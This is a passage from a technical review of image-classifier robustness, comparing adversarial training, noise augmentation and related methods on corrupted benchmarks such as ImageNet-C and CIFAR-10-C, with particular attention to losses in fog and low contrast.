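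Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they hold most of a photograph's information. A network can be nearly as accurate without fine detail, but not without shading. Another possible explanation is that fog noise copies only the strength of each pattern, so the patterns combine at random instead of lining up to form a haze, as they do in real or simulated fog. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

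Training on other corruptions didn't solve the problem with fog either. Yin and colleagues trained each network on nearly all the benchmark's corruptions, then tested it on one that had been left out. Accuracy on frosted-glass blur was 85.0%, compared with 56.8% after ordinary training, and on impulse noise it was 90.2%, compared with 54.3%. In fog it was 90.6%, barely above the ordinary network's 90.0%, although the training had included changes to brightness and contrast.

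Frequency doesn't fully predict whether training on noise helps with blur, or the reverse, even though both disturb fine detail. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained an ImageNet classifier further on 10,000 pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. The strongest blur training raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. But training on either corruption made almost no difference to accuracy on the other.

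The most successful method that Yin and colleagues tried was AutoAugment, which trains a network on pictures altered by a learned mixture of transformations. Its designers had tuned it for accuracy on clean pictures. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, since the benchmark tests those directly, and the resulting network still reached 94.6% accuracy in fog. Its average accuracy over all the corruptions was 86%, compared with 77% for ordinary training. Its error rate on each corruption was, on average, 64% of the ordinary network's, compared with 98% for noise augmentation. It did slightly worse than the ordinary network only on pixelated pictures.

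Yin and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the transformations. That is plausible, but a test of one policy can't show whether variety or a few particular transformations made the difference. AutoAugment also increased errors at some frequencies.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ordinary networks use fine detail because it helps them predict the label. Yin and colleagues filtered so much shading out of ImageNet pictures that people could see almost nothing in them. Networks trained and tested on these pictures still reached 50% accuracy. With the opposite filter, which left only blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%.

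*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains adversarial examples by patterns of this kind. It considers a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0, which means that it is correlated with the label.
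- It is robustly useful if the average of the minimum of y·f(x + δ), over all allowed perturbations δ, is at least some γ > 0. The correlation then survives an attack.
- It is useful but non-robust if it predicts the label on clean pictures but an attack can destroy or reverse the correlation.

Ordinary training favors any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not the feature is robust, so a network learns both kinds. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in two experiments on CIFAR-10.

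First, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training pictures. For each picture x, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced almost the same response as x in the layer just before the output of an adversarially trained network. The new picture therefore contained mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was accurate on the original test pictures and fairly robust to attack. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

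In the second experiment, they altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then used that label for training. To a person, the pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". Networks trained only on these pictures still did well on normal test pictures with correct labels, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the label in real photographs.

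The experiments don't show that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues cite examples by Preetum Nakkiran that don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular trained network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

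Non-robust features can be coarse patterns as well as fine detail. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary network spread their changes fairly evenly over all frequencies, while attacks on an adversarially trained network concentrated on low ones. Removing high frequencies, as JPEG compression does, therefore still leaves an attacker the lower ones to use. Adding a single strong wave pattern, with a norm of 24, reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 10%, though people could still recognise the objects. This attack requires no gradient and no search for each picture, so it is hard to distinguish from an unusual corruption.

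Justin Gilmer, who co-wrote the papers by Ford and Yin, and Dan Hendrycks, who co-created ImageNet-C, replied to Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. They argued that fragile features were a special case of a familiar problem, in which networks rely on superficial patterns that predict the label in the training data and then fail when conditions change, whether because of ordinary fog or, in the worst case, an attack. In their view, adversarial training mostly makes a network rely on different superficial patterns, so calling the result "robust" is misleading. They wanted researchers to use harder and more varied tests instead of concentrating on small perturbations.

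Their main example was a fall in accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% after adversarial training. They described this as a result for fog, but Ford and colleagues had measured it on the most severe contrast change. The 85.7% is also hard to reconcile with the 82% in the table above, which is an average over all five severities, since accuracy at the worst severity should be below that average. The argument doesn't depend on this example, because the table shows a loss of 17 points in fog.

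Ilyas and colleagues agreed that models should withstand much more than small perturbations. They added that most researchers had regarded errors under noise as a flaw that better models would remove, and had not considered that useful features might cause them.

### Texture and shape

Textures such as fur or bark seem fragile as features because noise and blur easily distort them. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified these pictures by texture, while people nearly always went by shape. Training on photographs repainted in artistic styles made networks rely more on shape than texture and improved their accuracy on corrupted pictures. The added robustness seemed to come from the reliance on shape.

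*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) reports that training on edge maps, which show little more than outlines, also made networks favour shape but didn't consistently help with corruptions. The repainted photographs may have helped simply because they made the training data more varied.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that networks favoured texture. In the pictures by Geirhos and colleagues, the texture covered the background as well as the object, and it included some colour and outlines. Participants answered by clicking icons of the objects' silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

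Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept only 28% when the researchers destroyed local shape by cutting each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffling the pieces. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76%, and a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe kept 62%. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, so these figures may exaggerate how much networks need local shape. But the small loss without texture makes it harder to blame poor robustness on reliance on texture alone.

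### Steering networks towards other frequencies

Relying on low frequencies does not seem to make networks more robust in general. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. Those that relied more on low frequencies were more robust to attack, but they were not consistently better on corrupted pictures. Some ability to use high frequencies went with higher accuracy on every kind of test except attacks. These results fit the trade-off between noise and fog, because gains on some corruptions can offset losses on others in an averaged score.

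*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that correlations of this kind can be misleading. It studied networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them more robust to attack. The more robust networks relied more on low frequencies and on a middle band, from 28 to 56 cycles per picture, that people need to recognise objects. Reliance on the middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

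The researchers then steered new networks towards each band by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Steering towards the middle band made networks less robust to attack, and stronger steering reduced their robustness further. Steering towards low frequencies made networks slightly more robust, although it changed their frequency preferences much more than imitating the brain had. Shao and colleagues conclude that these preferences are probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-like networks robust. They tested the networks against attacks but not against natural noise.

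For fog, the evidence that frequency preferences matter is more direct. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. Networks based most of their decisions on a few low frequencies, which often reflect shading or camera effects, although higher frequencies predicted the label better. Even the mildest fog reduced accuracy by up to 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test pictures improved accuracy by up to 40% in fog and up to 10% on undisturbed pictures. This helped CIFAR-10 networks very little, so the benefit depends on the task.

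*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found that relying on a few frequencies could help models handle corruptions that leave texture largely intact, but hurt them when a drawing or another rendition replaced the photograph.

### Robust features inside the network

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, compared ordinary CLIP with a version that had received further adversarial training. CLIP's layers process a picture one after another, and in the adversarially trained version the first layer had become a low-pass filter. Transplanting this layer into ordinary CLIP raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 55.0% on one set of pictures, and adding part of the next layer raised it to 80.7%. Transplanting the deeper layers added little robustness and reduced accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

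Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, looked for features that natural corruptions leave stable. They divided the change in a feature's output by the change in the picture:

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

Here z is the output for the clean picture x, and ẑ is the output for the corrupted picture h(x). A feature counts as robust if D is below a chosen threshold. In a ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell from early to later layers under both Gaussian noise and fog.

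The researchers then switched off half of the units in the network's first stage and retrained only a final layer on clean pictures. Networks that kept the more stable half lost less accuracy on corrupted pictures than those that kept the other half, and this held across 15 types of corruption. Some advantage was to be expected, because the researchers had identified the stable units using the same corruption they tested on.

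Early layers may lose some of their stability during training. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the early layers' responses to clean and corrupted pictures were most alike near the start of training and then drifted apart. Freezing these layers partway through training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting them to an earlier state and then training them slowly raised it to 43.1%. Networks tend to learn low-frequency structure first, so later training may add fine detail that helps on clean pictures but is easily disturbed.

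A network can also get better at classifying corrupted pictures without much change in its features. Gao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They measured how similar these features were for a clean picture and its blurred copy. Training on blur left the similarity almost unchanged, although the network classified blurred pictures more accurately and reached the right answer in an earlier layer.

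## Does adversarial training protect against natural noise?

Adversarial training makes networks more accurate on noisy pictures but less accurate on foggy and low-contrast ones, and researchers have disagreed about whether the gains outweigh the losses. Ford and colleagues found that they did on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the ImageNet-C benchmark for CIFAR-10 pictures. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were about ten percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks on corrupted pictures.

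### The conflicting results

The three papers used different networks, data and training radii. The radii below are in l-infinity norm:

| Study | Network and data | Training radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Laugros and colleagues | ResNet-18, five groups of ImageNet classes | Random, from about 1/255 to 13/255 | 0.85 | 0.84–0.85 |
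| Rusak and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Fixed by the network's makers | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Rusak and colleagues | ResNet-152, ImageNet | Fixed by the network's makers | 45.0% | 35.0% |

The percentages are average accuracies on corrupted pictures. The scores of 0.84 and 0.85 are accuracy on disturbed pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones.

The gain Ford and colleagues found came from only a few corruptions. Accuracy rose on eight of the 15 in their comparison and fell on seven. It rose most on frosted-glass blur, from 51.1% to 80.2%, and by 15.5 to 23.5 points on three kinds of noise. On the other 11, average accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.9%.

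The losses grew with severity. At the mildest reduction in contrast, the ordinary network scored 94.7% and the adversarially trained one 86.7%, about the same gap as on clean pictures. At the most severe reduction, they scored 85.7% and 55.3%, the figures Gilmer and Hendrycks cited. In the thickest fog, they scored 76.6% and 44.2%.

Laugros and colleagues thought ImageNet-C gave too much weight to some disturbances, since it has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, shifts or hidden objects. They built their own test from ten disturbances: noise, blur, interference patterns, blocked areas, shifts, rotations, flips, and changes to contrast, brightness and colour. They kept one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because networks trained on one kind also withstood the others. They left out JPEG compression because it hardly affected the ordinary network.

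The average score in their results stayed the same, but the scores for individual disturbances changed considerably. Training on PGD attacks raised the score for noise from 0.81 to 0.95 and for blur from 0.78 to 0.94. It lowered the score for contrast from 0.87 to 0.75, for brightness from 0.94 to 0.87 and for shifts from 0.89 to 0.81. These changes cancel out only because each disturbance counts equally. If noise counted three times and blur four times, as in ImageNet-C, and contrast and brightness were the only other disturbances, the average would rise from 0.82 to 0.91.

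"Independent" is therefore a poor description of the results, which look much like those on CIFAR-10. There is better evidence for independence in the other direction, when networks are trained on natural noise and then attacked. A network trained on all ten disturbances scored 0.01 under a PGD attack with full access to the network, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network.

Weighting can't explain the losses on ImageNet, because adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy even on Gaussian noise, from 29.3% to 20.5%. The largest losses were again in fog and at low contrast. Rusak and colleagues found that the ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 49.1% to 4.6% in fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% at low contrast. The only clear improvements were on snow and pixelated pictures, by three to four points.

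Much of the drop probably reflects a general loss of accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary network. On corrupted pictures, it kept about 48% of its clean accuracy, while the ordinary network kept about 52%. The two networks would therefore look fairly similar on the relative score that Laugros and colleagues used.

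Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported that adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, improved robustness to corruptions on a reduced version of ImageNet. But Rusak and colleagues point out that later work found this variant didn't make networks more robust to attack. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about whether resistance to attack helps with natural noise.

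### Choosing a smaller radius

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, noticed that earlier papers had used publicly available robust networks without adjusting the training radius. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at many different radii. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% at the usual l-infinity radius of 8/255, and 82.7% at the best radius, 1/255, which is one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

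Training in the l2 norm worked slightly better and reached 83.4% at a radius of 0.1. The best radius varied between corruptions:

| Pictures | Ordinary training | l2 radius 0.01 | l2 radius 0.1 | l2 radius 0.5 | l2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
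| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Low contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Kireev and colleagues attribute the peak to the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. A larger radius forces the network to ignore more non-robust features, which helps with noise but lowers accuracy on clean pictures. At an l2 radius of 0.1, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.6%, much less than accuracy on corrupted pictures rose. At larger radii, accuracy falls further on clean pictures and also falls on most corrupted ones. A network that has to resist strong attacks needs a larger radius than is best for natural noise.

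Fog and low contrast don't follow this pattern. Accuracy on both fell even at the smallest radius and kept falling as the radius grew, so choosing the radius carefully can limit the loss but not prevent it. This fits the frequency explanation, in which adversarial training makes a network depend more on the broad shading that fog disturbs.

The radius explains only part of the disagreement. At the same radius of 8/255, Ford and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points, while Kireev and colleagues found a loss of just under one point. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller network and other training settings. A wider network may withstand stronger attacks without losing as much accuracy. When they trained the same wide design that Ford and colleagues used, at the l-infinity radius that worked best for it, it scored 84.8%, compared with 75.6% after ordinary training, but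 they didn't report its score at 8/255.

The benefit almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the search on the larger pictures of ImageNet-100, which consists of every tenth ImageNet class. Accuracy on corrupted pictures was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with the best l-infinity radius and 48.4% with the best l2 radius. Clean accuracy hardly changed. A well-chosen radius may thus avoid the heavy losses on ImageNet.

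Adversarial training can also improve calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated network is right on about 80% of the pictures it classifies with 80% confidence. Calibration is useful under natural noise because a system could pass doubtful pictures to a person. On CIFAR-10-C, l2 training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.6 to 10.5 points. On ImageNet-100, l2 training reduced it only from 10.0 to 9.4, and l-infinity training increased it to 12.4.

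However, better calibration does not always mean a better network. On CIFAR-10-C, the calibration gap tended to shrink as the radius grew, even where accuracy was falling. As Kireev and colleagues note, a classifier that gave every label the same probability would be perfectly calibrated.

### How a tiny radius can help with large corruptions

Adversarial training within an l2 distance of 0.1 surprisingly helps against natural noise, even though all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C fall outside that radius. Gaussian noise moves a picture by 2.2 to 5.3 on average, the strongest change in brightness by almost 13, and even the mildest blur from poor focus by 0.43. Robustness to attack, by contrast, doesn't extend far beyond the training radius.

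The flat-boundary formula suggests why adversarial training can protect against random noise. Suppose a boundary lies 0.1 from a picture and the noise has σ = 0.1. The noise pushes the picture across the boundary with probability Φ(−1), or about 16%. If training moves the boundary 0.2 away from the picture, the probability falls to Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. An attacker, however, can aim a change straight at the boundary, so a change only slightly longer than 0.2 still succeeds.

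This argument is weaker for blur and fog, which don't move pictures in random directions. Kireev and colleagues say only that a similar mechanism may apply. The direction of a change matters as well as its length. At the highest severity, fog moves a picture by 10.2 and brightness by 13.0, yet training at a radius of 0.1 lowered average accuracy by 11 points on foggy pictures and by only 1.3 points on brightened ones.

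Another possible explanation is that adversarial training simply makes the loss change less steeply around each picture. For a very small l2 radius ε, the worst loss within the radius is approximately

L(x) + ε · ‖∇L(x)‖

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Training on the worst case then amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on steep gradients. Noise augmentation with very weak noise also acts as a gradient penalty. The researchers tested such a penalty directly and reached an accuracy of about 78%, well short of 83.4%. The search for damaging changes must therefore do something more.

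The l2 norm is also a poor measure of how severe a corruption is. As the elastic changes in CIFAR-10-C become more severe, their average l2 distance falls from 7.4 to 4.8. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried a perceptual distance called LPIPS, which compares the activity that two pictures produce in the layers of a network. For most types of corruption, LPIPS tracked a network's error rate more closely than l2 did.

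Finding the worst picture within a given LPIPS distance is slow, so the researchers devised a shortcut, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT). It adds small perturbations directly to the outputs of several layers, without requiring that any real picture could produce the results. RLAT scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the corrupted ImageNet-100 pictures, slightly better than l2 training on both. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT, versus 9.4 hours with an earlier perceptual method.

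### Comparison with noise augmentation

In the first comparison by Kireev and colleagues, l2 adversarial training scored 83.4% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80.5% for noise augmentation. The noise-trained network had overfit to one noise level, which they call σ-overfitting. Every training image had noise with σ = 0.05, and the network's loss was lowest near that level and higher when the noise was stronger or weaker.

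This can happen because Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 in 3,072 dimensions nearly always has a length close to 2.77. The noisy training pictures therefore lie on a thin shell around each clean picture, and a low average loss on the shell does not limit the loss inside it. Adversarial training did not have this problem, possibly because its perturbations are much shorter.

The remedy is to leave half of each training batch clean, as Rusak and colleagues had done. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 80.5% to 85.0% and on clean ones from 92.5% to 93.2%. The best noise level also rose, to σ = 0.1, so the improvement doesn't come only from the clean pictures. Ford and colleagues had used an intermediate method, adding noise to every picture but varying its strength from zero upwards, and their noise-trained network scored 81.2%.

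Leaving half of each batch clean helped even more on ImageNet-100, where accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 46.7% to 55.2%. However, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.4% to 83.8%, and some overfitting remained, with the network's loss about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45.

The 46.7% is below the 47.5% from ordinary training, and Kireev and colleagues blame σ-overfitting for this too. But the noise had a σ of only 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step in an 8-bit picture. A difference of 0.8 points from such faint noise could easily be due to chance.

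With half of each batch clean, noise augmentation beats both the best l2-trained network and RLAT on CIFAR-10-C. The researchers treat this result as illustrative only, because three of the 15 test corruptions are themselves kinds of noise. Averaging their published scores separately for noise and for the other corruptions gives a fairer comparison:

| Training | Three kinds of noise | Other twelve corruptions | All 15 |
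|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.9% | 80.1% | 74.6% |
| Noise on every picture | 84.6% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Noise on half of each batch | 89.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| l2 adversarial training | 81.6% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| RLAT | 84.8% | 84.0% | 84.1% |

Noise augmentation's lead comes almost entirely from the three kinds of noise. On the other twelve corruptions, it scores about the same as l2 adversarial training and RLAT. The differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, since RLAT's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three runs. So on corruptions that neither method had trained on, searching for the worst perturbation was no better than adding random noise.

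Rusak and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet with a method they call adversarial noise training. A small second network learns to generate noise that misleads the classifier as much as possible. Unlike an ordinary attack, it can't tailor the noise to a particular picture, and in the simplest version it draws the noise for each pixel independently. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored 47.7% on the twelve corruptions other than noise, compared with 47.1% after Gaussian noise augmentation, 42.3% after ordinary training and 32.0% after conventional adversarial training.

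On CIFAR-10-C, more varied alterations did better than either approach. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of a picture, reached 86.6%, and adding RLAT raised this to 88.5%. On the corrupted ImageNet-100 pictures, AugMix scored 52.3% alone and 54.8% with RLAT. Both scores beat RLAT alone (48.8%) but not noise on half of each batch (55.2%). Adversarial training may therefore be more useful alongside data augmentation than in place of it. Some of AugMix's advantage may arise because its alterations resemble the test corruptions, since one of them reduces the number of colour levels, which looks somewhat like JPEG compression.

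### Separate statistics for clean and adversarial pictures

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in a layer using its average and spread over a batch of pictures. Adversarial pictures can produce different averages from clean ones, so statistics from a mixed batch may suit neither. AdvProp, introduced by Cihang Xie and others in 2020, trains on both kinds of picture, with separate normalisation layers for each and the rest of the network shared. After training, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean pictures.

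In tests by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp scored 94.7% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 82.9% on corrupted ones, while plain l-infinity adversarial training scored 93.3% and 82.7%. The researchers concluded that plain adversarial training can do about as well on corruptions without AdvProp's separate layers, which can lengthen training by up to 50%.

That is true of the average, but AdvProp performs quite differently on individual corruptions. It scored 88.2% in fog, almost the same as the ordinary network's 88.5%, whereas l2 adversarial training scored 77.5%. At low contrast it lost eight points, less than l2 training did. But it averaged only 76.9% on the three kinds of noise, about five points less than l2 training.

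AdvProp averages 84.8% on the twelve corruptions other than noise, the highest of the methods compared here apart from those that use AugMix. That figure may be slightly off, because one of AdvProp's 15 published scores may be a misprint: they average 83.2%, not the reported 82.9%. If the fog score is right, separate statistics avoid most of the harm that adversarial training does in fog. A developer of a driving system might prefer that to a higher average.

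### Transformers respond differently

Most of the networks above are convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) instead divides the picture into patches and relates all of them to one another. In a large comparison on ImageNet, Tang and colleagues found that adversarial training made convolutional networks less robust on ImageNet-C but made transformers and MLP-Mixer, another patch-based design, more robust. Both convolutional and patch-based networks became more stable on ImageNet-P, which tests very small changes.

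Training only on adversarial pictures reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean pictures from 76.3% to 57.8%, but reduced that of ViT-B/16, a mid-sized transformer, only from 66.6% to 60.1%. When half of the training pictures were clean, the transformer's clean accuracy instead rose to 70.0%. Its ImageNet-C score, which is 100 minus the mean corruption error, rose from 30.0 to 42.3.

These gains came at a very large training radius of 16/255 and seem to contradict the case for a small radius, but they were measured against a weak baseline. The ordinary transformer was weak because Tang and colleagues trained all designs with the same simple recipe, and transformers usually need more varied data. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the same transformer's ImageNet-C score to 40.5 without any adversarial training. The adversarial images may have helped mainly by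 preventing the network from memorising its training set.

In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained ViT-B/16 with a full set of data augmentations and added adversarial images at a radius of only 0.5/255, again keeping half of each batch clean. The ImageNet-C score rose from 41.5 to 48.5, while clean accuracy fell only from 75.1% to 74.7%. The gain is much larger than on ImageNet-100 and supports using a small radius.

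The resulting transformer resisted weak attacks well but had almost no protection against strong ones. It scored 0.002% against the strongest attacks in the comparison, which could change each value by up to 8/255, while the transformer trained at 16/255 scored 7.6%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, ranks them separately for attacks and corruptions, which makes sense if the best radius for one is wrong for the other.

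Tang and colleagues don't explain why transformers benefit more, but normalisation may be part of the reason. In convolutional networks, clean and adversarial pictures can affect each other's normalisation statistics, which AdvProp was meant to prevent. ViT avoids this problem because it normalises each picture separately. None of these studies tested this explanation. ViT-B/16 is far smaller than current multimodal models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to them.

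The evidence on non-synthetic changes is mixed. Adversarial training made transformers more consistent under real differences in decoding and resizing. The standard deviation of ViT-B/16's accuracy across these settings fell from 0.65 to 0.39 points with the simple recipe, and from 0.41 to 0.38 with the full recipe. Convolutional networks became less robust to the same differences. On ImageNet-A, the set of difficult unaltered photographs, the transformer with the full recipe scored 6.5% without adversarial training and 6.6% with it. On the ImageNet-A classes that overlap with ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues measured accuracies of 5.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18, 5.5% after l2 adversarial training and 6.3% after RLAT.

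## Does training on noise protect against attacks?

Training on noise should give some protection against attacks, because if the decision boundary is flat, fewer errors on noisy inputs mean that the nearest error is farther away. On the curve drawings of Kindermans and Staats, it raised accuracy under attack from 13% to 93%. Results on photographs have been less encouraging. The network that Laugros and colleagues trained on ten kinds of disturbance had almost no accuracy under a PGD attack. Harsher training noise adds little protection, but adding noise again when the classifier is in use, and taking a vote across its predictions for several noisy copies of the input, adds a great deal.

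### Learning the most confusing noise

Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half the pictures in each batch. The strength of the noise mattered a lot, and the best σ was about 0.5, stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, where σ runs from 0.08 to 0.38. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and clean accuracy barely changed. Drawing σ at random from ImageNet-C's five levels gave nearly the same average accuracy but lower accuracy on the corruptions other than noise (45.2%, compared with 47.1%).

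Gaussian noise may not be the hardest noise for a given classifier, so adversarial noise training uses its second network, the generator, to look for harder noise:

minimise over θ the maximum over φ of [ the average of L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ drawn from p_φ ]

Here φ stands for the generator's parameters and p_φ for the distribution of its noise. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the maximum is outside the average, because a single distribution has to serve for all pictures. Training goes as follows:

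1. The generator turns Gaussian random numbers into noise, treating each pixel separately. A scaling step gives the noise a fixed l2 length, so the generator can change its character but not its size.
2. The generator's parameters change so as to raise the classifier's loss.
3. The classifier trains on a batch in which half the pictures are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator and 20% have noise from earlier versions of it.
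4. At intervals, a new generator trained from scratch against the current classifier replaces the old one, which may have got stuck.

The earlier versions in step 3 keep the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 48.9%, slightly lower than with plain Gaussian noise.

To measure tolerance to noise, Rusak and colleagues increased the noise on each picture until the classifier made an error, and recorded the median l2 length. They also attacked the networks:

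| Training | Gaussian noise needed for an error | Learned noise needed for an error | ImageNet-C | Attack, l2 radius 0.12 | Attack, l-infinity radius 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 15.7 | 39.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.8 | 31.8 | 49.4% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 136.7 | 95.4 | 51.1% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | – | – | 29.1% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

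Adversarial noise training made the network tolerate 3.5 times as much Gaussian noise, but it protected against attacks hardly better than training on plain Gaussian noise did. The attacks were also extremely weak. They used a change of 0.001, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store and about a thirtieth of the 8/255 commonly used on CIFAR-10. Even so, they made the noise-trained networks lose more than 60% of their correct answers. Rusak and colleagues ran these attacks only to check that noise training hadn't made the network easier to fool, and it hadn't.

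The generator doesn't take the picture as input, so its noise still moves the picture almost entirely in directions that an attack wouldn't use. This is probably why the harsher noise doesn't help more. A variant that correlates the noise within patches of 3 by 3 pixels did better on snow, which this noise resembles. Combined with repainted photographs, the variant reached 52.6% on ImageNet-C, the best result in the comparison.

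AugMix scored 48.3% on ImageNet-C. With the three kinds of noise left out of the test, it scored 50.4%, more than either form of noise training alone, and its clean accuracy of 77.5% was higher than the ordinary network's. Rusak and colleagues didn't attack it, but there is less reason to expect protection from AugMix than from noise training. Gaussian noise pushes a picture a little way in every direction, including the attacker's. AugMix's alterations, such as reducing the number of colour levels, cover far fewer directions, so a network can classify all the altered pictures correctly and still have a decision boundary close to the original.

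### Penalising the worst random losses

In ordinary noise augmentation, a picture that fails in one noisy copy out of a hundred adds little to the average loss. Probabilistically robust learning, the method of Robey and colleagues, gives such failures more weight. For a tolerance ρ, the ideal objective would be the loss that only a share ρ of the random changes exceed. That quantity is awkward to minimise, so they borrowed a substitute from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). It is the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes:

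CVaR = the minimum over α of [ α + (1/ρ) · the average of max(L(θ, x + δ, y) − α, 0) ]

The best α is the threshold above which the highest fraction ρ of the losses lies. With ρ = 0.1 and 20 random copies of a picture, CVaR is the average of the two highest losses. During training, the algorithm draws random copies of each picture, adjusts α until about a fraction ρ of the losses lies above it, and changes the network to lower those losses. Unlike an attack, it never follows the gradient with respect to the picture.

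In theory, making a model robust adds much less error if a small share of changes is left out. Robey and colleagues showed that for a simple linear classifier, as for the linear regression mentioned earlier, the extra error from withstanding most random changes disappears as the number of dimensions n grows. For the classifier, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, because most random changes move a picture towards the boundary by only about 1/√n of their length.

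The same geometry limits what the method can do against an attacker. Robey and colleagues made 100 copies of every CIFAR-10 test picture, adding uniform noise of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. Their network classified at least 99 of the copies correctly for 88.6% of the pictures, compared with 82.3% after PGD training and 79.2% after noise augmentation. Under a PGD attack of the same radius, its accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% after PGD training.

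Lowering the tolerance ρ made networks more robust to attack but less accurate on clean pictures. On the MNIST digits, the method kept 26% accuracy under attack, compared with 5% for noise augmentation and 94% for PGD training.

### What 229 trained models show

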